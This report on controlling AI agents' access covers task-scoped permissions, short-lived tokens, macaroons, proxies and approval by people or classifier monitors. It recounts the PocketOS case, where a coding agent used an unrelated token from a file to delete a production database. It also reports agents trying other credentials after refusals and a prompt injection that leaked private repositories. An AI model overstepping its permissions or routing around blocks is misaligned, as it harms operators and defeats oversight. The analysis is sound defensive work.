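A well-chosen argument limit could probably have stopped the command, but it is easy to choose one after reading the postmortem. AWS had relied on removing and replacing servers for as long as S3 had existed, and people have little reason to write new limits for a procedure with that record.

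### Permissions that change during a task

All of the policies above assume that someone can tell at the start what the task involves. That is true of "Mark these reservations as expired", but "Find out why the checkout is slow and fix it" could require changes to almost any system, and neither Maya nor a classifier can know which ones until the agent has found the fault.

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege for cases like that of a coding assistant whose GitHub token gave it access to about 40 tools when it needed two. They cite a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A read-only token for one repository would have prevented that attack, but the protection would have lasted only until the next task needed broader access.

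Under this proposal, the agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can ask for more, up to a maximum set by its owner. Some operations and combinations are always forbidden. Each extra permission uses up part of a budget for every minute the agent holds it, and the budget refills over time. The agent can see the rates and give permissions back early. If the budget runs out, the software that issues credentials withdraws all the extra permissions, whatever the agent does.

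The price per minute is

cost = s × (the sum of h × w over all extra permissions),

where *w* is the power of a permission (for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering), *h* is a surcharge that grows when the agent keeps asking, and *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. The main forbidden combination is untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out or change something outside. An agent with one of the three has *s* = 1.5, and with two it has *s* = 3. The system always refuses the third.

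In the paper's simulation, an agent has to repair a failing build in a public repository. It has already read public comments, which count as untrusted text, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access would add a way to send information out, so reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes, then requests write access, at a slightly higher combined rate of 14, and gives up both permissions six minutes later, having used 93 units. If it had requested both permissions for twenty minutes at the start, it would have used 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

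Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and haven't tested the whole system. The experiment with labelled tools tested a small part of the idea, without a budget or enforcement. The prices alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools.

A more basic problem is that the budget is measured in minutes, but a catastrophic command, such as deleting a database, can take one call. The paper acknowledges that its scheme limits exposure rather than harm, and proposes either forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for them every time. In its example, the agent can't delete anything, which works well for a coding assistant. But an operations agent's task sometimes is to delete something, and then the budget offers little protection.

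### Official guidance and the cost of following it

Governments and experts asked for narrower access in 2026. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance lists privilege escalation, in which an agent gains more access than it should have, among the new risks. TechInformed reports that the NSA's announcement lists privilege first among five areas of risk.

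Experts who met in Singapore in May went further and asked developers to base an agent's permissions on its current task instead of its lasting identity, and to adjust them as the task changes. They also want companies that deploy agents to require new authorisation for anything outside the task. China's industry ministry has told companies not to give agents administrator privileges. These are recommendations, so a company that finds task-level limits too expensive can ignore them.

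Limiting permissions does slow work down. If Noyan's rate of 21% held at Maya's company, an agent with 50 tasks a day would lack a permission it needed in about ten of them. Usually somebody would lose a few minutes granting it, but during an outage customers would wait too. A false denial might also lead the agent to turn to somebody else's credential, as in Lim and Neo's sessions. That was rare there, but ten false denials a day would give the agent many chances to look for other ways to get access.

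Limiting permissions also takes upkeep, because somebody has to judge how powerful each tool is, and those judgments can differ. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues had a language model label 3,264 tools and an independent person label a sample of 150. The two agreed on whether a tool reads, writes or administers in 82% of cases. In most of the disagreements, the model chose "write" and the person chose "administer", a difference that matters on a production system. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, far too many to label carefully by hand. A company needs labels only for the tools it uses, but it has to recheck a tool's label whenever the tool changes.

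Over time, nearly all the pressure is towards wider permissions, because someone complains the same day if an agent lacks a permission, but nobody notices an unneeded one until something goes wrong. Parkinson and colleagues report that users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. They propose a regular review that suggests adding permissions the agent keeps requesting and removing those it never uses, with the owner making the decision. They admit that a series of reasonable additions can still produce a role that is far too broad. The review is particularly weak on destructive permissions that are rarely used. If an operations agent needs to delete an environment twice a year, the review would suggest removing that permission, and an owner who remembers the last outage may well decide to keep it.

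## The case for credentials that cover one task and then expire

If an operations agent needs to delete an environment twice a year, a permanent role leaves that permission available on the other 363 days. With just-in-time access, the agent instead receives a credential when a task begins, and that credential covers only that task and expires soon afterwards. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) also defines a stricter rule, zero standing privilege, under which an agent holds no credential between tasks.

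The best-known accident that supports this approach involved a token someone had created for a small job and left in a file.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database with Railway, a cloud host. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the accident in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

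Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is Railway's name for a disk that holds an application's data. It needed an API token to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a one-line command that called Railway's `volumeDelete` operation, and Railway's API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

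The volume held the production database, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, but he doesn't say when he started counting.

The next morning, rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

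Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the same main events. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, and the API treated the agent's request like one from any deployment script.

Other accounts differ on three points, which the statements of the people involved mostly settle.

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April. Crane's post mentions a Friday afternoon and calls 23 April "the day before our incident". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, an ABC News report (Leib, 2026), dates the accident to Saturday the 25th, probably because Crane published the post that day.

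Nobody asked the agent to delete anything. Both Crane and Abdelwahab describe the deletion as the agent's own attempt to get past an obstacle. However, the AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, which might suggest that the agent misread an order. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab quotes the prompt, so the exact task is still unknown.

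Railway recovered the data, though some reports don't mention this. When Crane wrote his first post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible, and Techzine wrote that the data of the past few months "could not be fully recovered". But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a later post by Crane, dated 27 April, announcing the recovery. (ABC News dates the announcement to Sunday the 26th, a difference that time zones could explain.) Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch.

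PocketOS seems to have lost little or no data permanently, but its recent data was missing for about two days. Crane had reason to fear worse, because a Railway employee had told another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, Railway support thread, 2026). The recovery apparently relied on separate off-site backups that Crane didn't know about.

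When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This "confession" got a lot of attention, but a language model can write a plausible explanation of any event in its conversation. The reply is therefore weak evidence of what led to the command, and the token is better documented than the agent's reasons.

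### Which limit would have stopped the deletion?

Crane and Railway disagree about how narrow the token could have been. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", allowing everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can cover a single environment. Apps can also use OAuth, a standard that lets users sign in and grant an app particular permissions. The token in the file was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made this the easiest choice and didn't make the differences obvious.

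Crane was therefore wrong that nothing narrower existed. His complaint was still partly justified, because none of the three token types, as Abdelwahab describes them, limits which operations the holder may perform. If PocketOS wanted to change domains in production, it needed a token that worked in production, and that token could presumably delete volumes there too. A staging token would have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS couldn't have used it to change production domains.

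An expiry time would have worked whatever the token's scope. Crane needed the token for domain changes, which take minutes. If it had expired after 15 minutes, it would most likely have been invalid by the time the agent found it.

Giving the agent its own narrow role would not have been enough, because the agent used somebody else's credential, and a role restricts only requests made under that role. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argues in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* that an agent needs its own account with least-privilege permissions, which is good advice in general.

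### How an agent gets a short-lived credential

Suppose Maya's agent has to delete the unused staging disk `reports-test`. With short-lived credentials, it has no permission to delete anything when she gives the order. It gets the permission in five steps:

1. The agent's software proves its identity. The platform that runs the agent can vouch for it with a signed document, so nobody has to keep a password in a file. SPIFFE, a standard that Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend for agents, provides identities of this kind, which belong to a running program and not to a person.
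2. The agent asks a broker, a service that issues credentials, for permission to delete one disk in staging on Maya's behalf.
3. The broker checks the request against the company's rules and against the task, for example by looking for an open ticket from Maya about staging disks.
4. The broker signs a token that lists the permitted operation, the target and the expiry time.
5. The agent sends the token with its command. The cloud system checks the signature, the scope and the time, and runs the command. After the expiry time it rejects the token.

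*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, standardises the messages for the second and fourth steps. The agent sends a "subject token", which represents Maya, and can add an "actor token", which represents the agent itself. It can also name the service where it will use the new token and the scope it requests. The broker replies with the new token and should include its lifetime in seconds. In the standard's example, the new token is valid for one minute.

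The broker can issue a token for impersonation or one for delegation. With impersonation, the receiving system can't tell the agent from Maya. A delegation token identifies both, so the log can show that the agent acted for her. This restores the accountability that is lost when an agent uses a person's login.

A careless request can still produce a dangerous token. Suppose the agent wants to delete a disk in staging and, for comparison, read the list of disks in production. If it asks for both permissions and both environments in one request, the standard combines every scope with every target, giving the agent four permissions, including one to delete disks in production. The agent should instead make a separate request for each environment, asking only for the permission it needs there.

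The standard also doesn't link the new token to the old one. If an administrator revokes Maya's token, the agent's token generally keeps working until it expires, which is a good reason to keep its lifetime short. A broker that doesn't check who is asking lets anyone with a stolen token trade it for others.

The third step is the hardest, and the standard leaves it to each company. A broker that approved everything would still comply with it. A better broker can confirm that Maya has an open task about staging disks, but it can't determine whether anyone still needs `reports-test`. Like Noyan's classifier, it may also withhold a permission that the task requires.

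### Tokens that the holder can narrow but not widen

The broker doesn't have to issue every narrow token itself. *Macaroons*, a 2014 paper by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, describes a token whose holder can add restrictions, called caveats, but can't remove them.

The design uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. Suppose the cloud system has a secret key *K* and wants to give Maya a token for staging that expires at 2:15 p.m. It computes

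s₀ = HMAC(*K*, token number)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "environment = staging")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time before 14:15").

Maya receives the token number, the two caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. Before she hands the token to her agent, she can add "operation = read" by computing s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "operation = read") and replacing s₂ with s₃. The agent can't remove the new caveat because it would need s₂, which its copy doesn't contain. When the agent uses the token, the cloud system recomputes the whole chain from *K*, compares the result with s₃, and then checks that the request satisfies every caveat. If a token carries two time limits, both have to hold, so adding one can't extend the token's life.

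If Railway had used tokens like this, Crane could have limited his to domain changes and to one afternoon, as long as Railway's system understood those restrictions. He wouldn't have had to wait for Railway to offer that type of token. Caveats can limit the arguments of a request or the network address it comes from. They can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that nobody has revoked the token. Birgisson and colleagues write that the tokens are efficient enough to last only seconds.

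An agent given a narrowed copy can still use Maya's broader token, though, if that token is in a file the agent can read. Adoption is also a problem. In the basic design, only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it. Slides by Neil Madden (2024) list the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons.

### Keeping the secret away from the model

An agent can also work without holding a credential. It sends its request to a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the cloud system. The proxy checks the request, attaches the credential, forwards the request and returns the result. The credential never appears in the text that the language model reads, so the model can't copy it into a file or reuse it in another command. Birgisson and colleagues note that this arrangement adds delay and requires trusting the proxy with everything that passes through it.

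Railway sells something similar. Its server for AI tools uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to other software. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may reach. According to Abdelwahab, the tokens are short-lived and never stored on disk. He also writes that because the server offers only predefined tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." That claim is too strong, since an agent can use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

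Crane had warned three days earlier that the server relied on the same authorisation model that had failed him. Abdelwahab's description makes it sound safer, at least in how long tokens last and how many projects they cover. But even a perfect server would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent never went through it. The agent sent a command straight to the API with a token from a file, and the API accepted it.

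### What a 15-minute limit does and doesn't prevent

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. A 15-minute token lasts 900 seconds, so an agent could make 100 such deletions before the token expired. Even the one-minute token in the standard's example leaves time for six.

Shortening the lifetime further doesn't help much, because systems normally check a token only when the request arrives. If the agent sends a deletion one second after it gets the token, the deletion goes ahead even if the token expires before the data is gone. A token that works only once would help more, because the agent could still make one terrible mistake but couldn't repeat it in a loop over every disk.

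So expiry barely protects against an error made during the task. Only the scope can prevent one, and only if whoever set it named the right disk.

Expiry does far more about forgotten tokens. Suppose a company changes a domain once a week and creates a new 15-minute token each time. Each week has 10,080 minutes, so a working token exists for about 0.15% of the time. An agent that opened the file at a random moment would have about one chance in 670 of finding a token that still worked, whereas a permanent token always works. (The moments aren't really random. If a developer changes a domain during the same hour in which the agent is working, the chance is more like one in four.)

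This benefit disappears if the company stores a long-lived credential that can be used to get short-lived tokens. A developer who tires of signing in may save a refresh token or the password that a program uses to authenticate to the broker. An agent that finds either can request a new token.

### When the agent looks for another key

The PocketOS agent started with a credential that didn't work, as did the agents in Lim and Neo's simulations that later used a colleague's credential. In both cases, the system blocked the agent as intended, and the agent then looked for a way around the block.

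This is a problem for short-lived credentials because they cause more refusals. Suppose Maya's agent does 50 tasks a day, and 4% of them run longer than the 15 minutes its token allows. The agent would be refused twice a day, or about 500 times in a working year, while a permanent credential would cause none of those refusals. If another usable credential were always within reach and Lim and Neo's rates of 1% to 6% held, the agent would use somebody else's credential between 5 and 30 times a year. Few of those uses would destroy anything, and rates from a simulation may not carry over to a real company.

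Part of the answer is to make refusals rarer and easier to resolve. The agent's software can renew a token before it expires, as long as the task is still open, so that the model never receives an error. When the broker does refuse, its reply can include a way to request access, so that requesting it is easier than searching for another credential.

The company also has to remove the other keys, which is a much bigger job than writing the agent's role. Any credential an agent can read is part of its access, so somebody has to search project folders, settings files, old scripts, logs and anywhere else the agent can read, and revoke the tokens they find.

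Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an estimate that machine identities, which include programs' accounts and API tokens, outnumber people in companies by more than 80 to 1. At that ratio, a company with 200 employees would have over 16,000 machine identities. Most are probably harmless in the hands of an agent working on one project, but someone has to identify the exceptions.

Since no search will find everything, also restricting what the agent can read is safer. A company can run the agent in a container, a closed-off environment that holds only the files for the task, instead of on a developer's laptop among years of old projects. It can also block the container's direct connection to the cloud provider, so that every request must go through the proxy. If the agent still finds a token, it has no way to send it to the provider. This would have stopped the command at PocketOS even with the permanent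 token still in the file.

Hosts can also help by making every new token expire unless the customer chooses otherwise, so that fewer customers would need to know about the danger of long-lived ones. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) attributes the accident to a "long-lived account-scoped token", and Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. Abdelwahab says Railway will reconsider how it presents the different types of token.

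### When the identity service fails

Short-lived credentials make every task depend on the service that issues them, whereas an agent with permanent credentials can keep working while that service is down.

Google had an outage of this kind on 14 December 2020. For about 47 minutes, people couldn't use Gmail, YouTube and other Google services that required sign-in, although the services themselves were mostly working. Google's incident report traced the outage to its User ID Service, which handles the credentials for every account. Google was moving that service to a new system for allocating capacity, but parts of the old system were still running and wrongly reported the service's usage as zero, so an automatic process cut its quota. The service could then no longer update its data, and it began rejecting requests, as it does for security when its data is out of date.

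How much an outage like this would disrupt a company's agents depends on how long their tokens last. If agents get their tokens at staggered times, an outage of length *D* cuts off a share of them equal to *D*/*L*, where *L* is the lifetime of a token, up to a maximum of all of them. In a 47-minute outage:

| Lifetime of a token | Agents cut off by the end | How long a forgotten token stays usable |
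|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 100% | up to 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 78% | up to 1 hour |
| 8 hours | 10% | up to 8 hours |

In the 47-minute identity service outage, agents with 15-minute tokens would all lose access within the first 15 minutes and stay locked out for the remaining 32. Eight-hour tokens would keep most agents running, but a forgotten token could be misused for up to eight hours instead of 15 minutes. Companies that use agents to repair outages have the most to lose, because the agents may lose access just when they are needed. The people fixing the identity service may also be unable to sign in, so they need emergency access that doesn't depend on it.

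Renewing early makes the trade-off less severe. If agents replace their one-hour tokens after 30 minutes, every token has at least 30 minutes left when the outage starts, and the share cut off falls from 78% to about 57%. Macaroons would help more, since a holder can make a more restricted one without contacting any service. A supervising program could hold an eight-hour token and derive 15-minute tokens from it for each task, even during an outage. The company would then have to keep the eight-hour token somewhere that no agent can read.

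Access can also fail at the account level. In May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline, according to a note added to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). No identity service failed in that case, and a token's lifetime makes no difference when a company's whole account is suspended.

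### Standards for agent identity in late 2026

Companies can already build most of this from existing standards such as OAuth 2.0 token exchange (RFC 8693), which was written for web services in general but also works for agents. The main gap is in handling chains of agents. If Maya's agent passes work to a sub-agent, which calls a tool, which calls the cloud provider, the provider should be able to see every party involved. RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier actors, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that it has no common rules for preserving and checking that list from one exchange to the next. They propose six formats that disclose different amounts of the chain.

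*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a related gap. Different kinds of token represent an agent and its user differently, and no agreed label shows whether the actor is a person, a program or an AI agent.

Both documents are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most of the internet's technical standards, and neither is a standard yet. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after about six months unless somebody renews it. McGuinness's draft expires on 1 November 2026, and the one by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December.

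In 2026, the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the standards agency NIST, began a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka, writing in April, took this as a sign that official US standards would follow. Until they do, a company has to choose its own way of identifying agents, and its cloud provider may not recognise it.

These efforts mostly concern how a token should describe an agent and the person it works for. That will make logs easier to read and rules for agents easier to write, but only when an agent uses a token issued to it. The token at PocketOS was Crane's, and Railway could not have known from it that an agent was sending the command.

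## The case for second-party approval, with emergency access as the exception

A narrow, short-lived token doesn't stop a bad command within its scope, but someone else might catch the command if they had to review it before it ran.

Google already requires a colleague to review code before release. In *Zero Touch Prod*, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) ask why production changes should be any different.

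### Google's three routes into production

Google's Zero Touch Prod project requires every production change to be made by automation without human involvement, validated by software beforehand, or made by a person through an audited break-glass mechanism.

Czapiński and Wolafka want to prevent mundane accidents. An engineer means to shut down a service in a cluster that has no user traffic, but mistypes the cluster's name, pastes the wrong command or uses the wrong terminal window. Another engineer writes a quick script to reboot some servers and delete old data. A wildcard error makes the script target every machine, and it takes effect at once because nobody reviewed it and nothing limits its speed.

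Software alone can catch some of these mistakes. Google's safety checks can block the shutdown of a service that still has user traffic, prevent separate systems from rebooting too many machines at once, or freeze all changes during an outage. For other sensitive changes, Google has a second person approve them through programs it calls safe proxies.

Google describes one of these, the Tool Proxy, in a published case study. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a job on Borg, the system that runs programs across Google's machines:

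1. The engineer types the usual command, `borg kill`, with a prefix that sends it to the proxy instead of the servers.
2. The proxy checks a policy to confirm that the caller belongs to the administrators' group.
3. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy requests approval and waits. An approval service notifies the people who can give it, in this case the administrators' leads.
4. One of the leads reviews the request and approves it.
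5. The proxy runs the command and returns the result to the engineer.

The proxy logs every call and check. It runs each command under the caller's identity and gives nobody extra privileges. Except in emergencies, the servers refuse administrative commands that don't come through the proxy.

In Google's example, the policy accepts any parameters after the word `borg` once a lead has approved, so the lead has to notice if the engineer named the wrong job. Approvers can miss such errors, as peer reviewers at Atlassian did with the wrong identifiers in a deletion script. An approval request should therefore show what each identifier refers to. Maya's colleague would learn very little from "delete disk 8841", but "delete `seating-2`, production, last read four minutes ago" would probably make him stop.

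### Which route fits an AI agent?

Google's reasons for trusting automation mostly don't apply to agents, even though agents also work without a person at the keyboard. Czapiński and Wolafka want the system that runs jobs to verify that colleagues reviewed both a program's source code and its settings. They concede that automation makes mistakes too, but claim those mistakes are easier to fix than people's, because a company has to fix a program only once, whereas people keep joining and leaving a team.

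Nobody can review an agent's commands before a task starts, because the agent writes them during the task. It may also handle the same request differently from one day to the next. If it makes a mistake, a company can change its instructions or replace the model, but neither guarantees that the mistake won't happen again. An agent is therefore more like the engineer and the quick script than reviewed automation, so its changes belong on the second route, with validation before they run.

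An agent that can only choose from reviewed playbooks is closer to automation. In a walkthrough by Google Cloud, an agent investigates a failing service, recommends a standard playbook that restarts the affected tasks, and fills in the details from the alert. An engineer reads the proposal and approves it. The restart is ordinary automation, so the engineer only has to judge whether the playbook and its details are right. Lee (2026) points out in *Google's Gemini SRE Playbook* that the incident was simulated. The walkthrough therefore shows how Google wants this to work but gives no evidence of how well it does. Google Cloud expects the human step to change as it gains confidence in its agents.

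### Approval at an agent's pace

Google designed its approval step for engineers, who don't type hundreds of sensitive commands a day. In Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, Zelesko says the pace of production changes is "increasing dramatically" with agents doing work on people's behalf.

If Maya's agent makes 400 calls a day and she spends 30 seconds approving each one, approvals will take her three hours and twenty minutes a day, which nobody will keep up for long.

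The most detailed figures on how people respond to approval prompts come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic's better evidence of inattention is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as disliking the design, so the two rates don't measure the same judgement.

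In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked only about 5%.

The testers had no live systems or data of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Each was also approving work in their own session, unlike the colleague in Google's example, who was asked to examine one unusual request. So the experiment is good evidence against asking people to approve a stream of commands, but much weaker evidence against asking them to approve an occasional deletion.

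Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. If a company requires approval too often, its staff may turn it off entirely.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. If six of the agent's 400 calls delete or overwrite something in production, a colleague could spend five minutes reviewing each of the six and finish in half an hour. That depends on software picking out the right six, and on the colleague knowing the systems well enough to judge each call in that time.

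### Can a reviewing model be the second party?

Anthropic's other remedy is auto mode, which replaces the user's approval with a classifier, a language model instructed to judge commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%.

An inattentive person adds very little to a decent automated check. The testers refused only six of the commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

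Anthropic also tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. It missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out cases nobody noticed. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees, a rate that would mean one or two false alarms a day for Maya's agent.

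In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to overwriting the repository's history.

How often this happens probably depends on how vaguely people write. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of four chores, such as cleaning up branches and restarting services, with instructions that varied in how specific they were. Auto mode let through 81% of the risky actions. Some never reached the classifier, but it missed 70% of those that did. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human verification. Vague instructions are common in operations,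 though, and Anthropic's 17% may be too low for them.

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies any action that would cross the boundary of Codex's sandbox, the closed-off environment it works in. OpenAI reports that sessions now stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it checks. Anthropic treats a 97% approval rate by people as a sign of reflexive clicking, so OpenAI's 99% isn't reassuring unless we also know how many of the approved actions were dangerous.

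A reviewing model fits the definition of second-party approval, since something other than the author has to agree. It may be more independent than a colleague in some ways. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a request from a manager or senior engineer, and that approval has little value if people can't say no. A model isn't under that pressure. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier's input, so the agent can't argue for its command.

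But without the tool results, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's number or made it up. A second person in Google's system could check. A reviewer and an agent from the same family of models may also make the same mistakes.

The bigger weakness is mistaken instructions. Auto mode compares a command with what the user asked for, so if Maya tells the agent to delete the wrong disk, a classifier that takes her request as consent will allow it. A reviewing model is a reasonable second party for actions the user didn't request, but not for mistaken instructions, unless it can also look up what a disk contains and who uses it.

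Anthropic itself doesn't recommend relying on auto mode alone here. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

A classifier can stop an agent before a person would notice anything. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

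Refusals also have to be enforced, because agents sometimes try to get around them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a gate outside the agent rejected one destructive request seven times while the agent tried different credentials. OpenAI tells Codex not to seek the same result by other means and ends Codex's turn after three consecutive refusals, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Auto mode also stops after three consecutive refusals, or 20 in a session, and returns the decision to the user.

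### The Facebook outage of 4 October 2021

Approval can fail because the approving tool is broken, as happened at Facebook in an outage that also disabled the engineers' usual means of repair.

The main source is an account of Facebook's 2021 outage that its head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, published the next day. Facebook's backbone is the network of fibre-optic cables that links its data centres around the world. Engineers often take part of it offline for maintenance, for example to repair a cable or update a router. During one of these jobs, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook's audit tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug and didn't.

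The second failure followed automatically. Facebook's smaller facilities run its DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. These servers also announce to the rest of the internet how to reach them. If a DNS server can't contact the data centres, it withdraws its announcement. This is a sensible design when a single site has a faulty connection. On 4 October every site lost contact and all the servers withdrew their announcements, so nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

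According to Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, the outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time and took down Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

Engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the network. The out-of-band network, a separate connection that companies keep for such cases, was down too. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate had also stopped working because they needed DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, which it had built to be hard to enter, with equipment that is hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers had to complete the secure access procedures before they could confirm the fault and restore the backbone.

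Reports at the time also said that staff couldn't get into their buildings. TechTarget cites an employee who told a *New York Times* reporter that the electronic badges had failed, and DatacenterDynamics reports that staff couldn't use the company's security login either. Janardhan doesn't mention badges and attributes the delay to the normal physical security. Both accounts may be true, but there is less evidence for the badge failure.

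After restoring the backbone, the engineers still had to bring the load back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and turning everything back on at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had practised for this in its "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but it had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone. The engineers restored the load without another large failure. DatacenterDynamics put the total length of the outage at seven hours.

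### Would a second person have stopped it?

It is hard to say, because Facebook has never published the command. A spokesman told Communications of the ACM that the company had nothing to add. BTW Media notes that the account comes from Facebook, not from an independent investigation.

It isn't clear even who or what sent the command. Janardhan doesn't say, but Communications of the ACM reports that the system managing the backbone's capacity sent it during maintenance. If that's right, the outage began with automation, Google's first route, and the check from the second route failed to stop it.

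A human approver would have received a request to measure capacity during routine maintenance, and would most likely have approved it because the command's purpose was harmless, even though its effect was not. The same problem affects any scheme that lets an agent run "read-only" commands without review, as Claude Code does with a fixed list of tools for reading and searching files. Such a scheme is safe only if those tools can't change anything. An approver would have had a much better chance of catching the danger if the request had included a dry run showing every backbone link going down.

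Critics objected to how much depended on one tool. Fred Cohen, a security researcher, told Communications of the ACM that no single act should have such consequences and that all tools have bugs. Even a well-tested checker can fail, so the systems behind it need their own limits. If the routers had accepted the change one region at a time, the bug would probably have caused only a regional outage, and the engineers would have kept their access.

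Companies should also decide what happens when a checker gives no answer. Refusing by default is safer for a deletion. That would have helped Facebook only if its tool crashed, and Facebook doesn't explain whether the tool crashed or examined the command and wrongly passed it.

### How to design emergency access

A company that requires approval for every dangerous change needs a way to act when approval is impossible. Czapiński and Wolafka's slides give different steps for different failures:

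| What has failed | What engineers can do |
|---|---|
| The approval service | Contact the service's engineers, or ask to run the operation without a second person and give a reason, which should probably alert security staff |
| Something the proxy depends on | Contact that service's engineers or use its own break-glass mechanism, or ask the proxy's engineers to turn on an emergency mode, for example one that stores audit logs locally |
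| The proxy itself | Ask for temporary membership of the groups that have direct access to production |

Each fallback removes as few safeguards as possible. If only the approval service is down, the command still goes through the proxy, which checks permissions and logs the command. Engineers get direct access only if the proxy has also failed, and that access is temporary.

None of these steps would have helped Facebook's engineers much, because they all need a working network. Emergency access can't depend on the systems it is meant to repair, including the network, DNS, the login system and the door locks. This is difficult because companies tend to build their tools on their own services.

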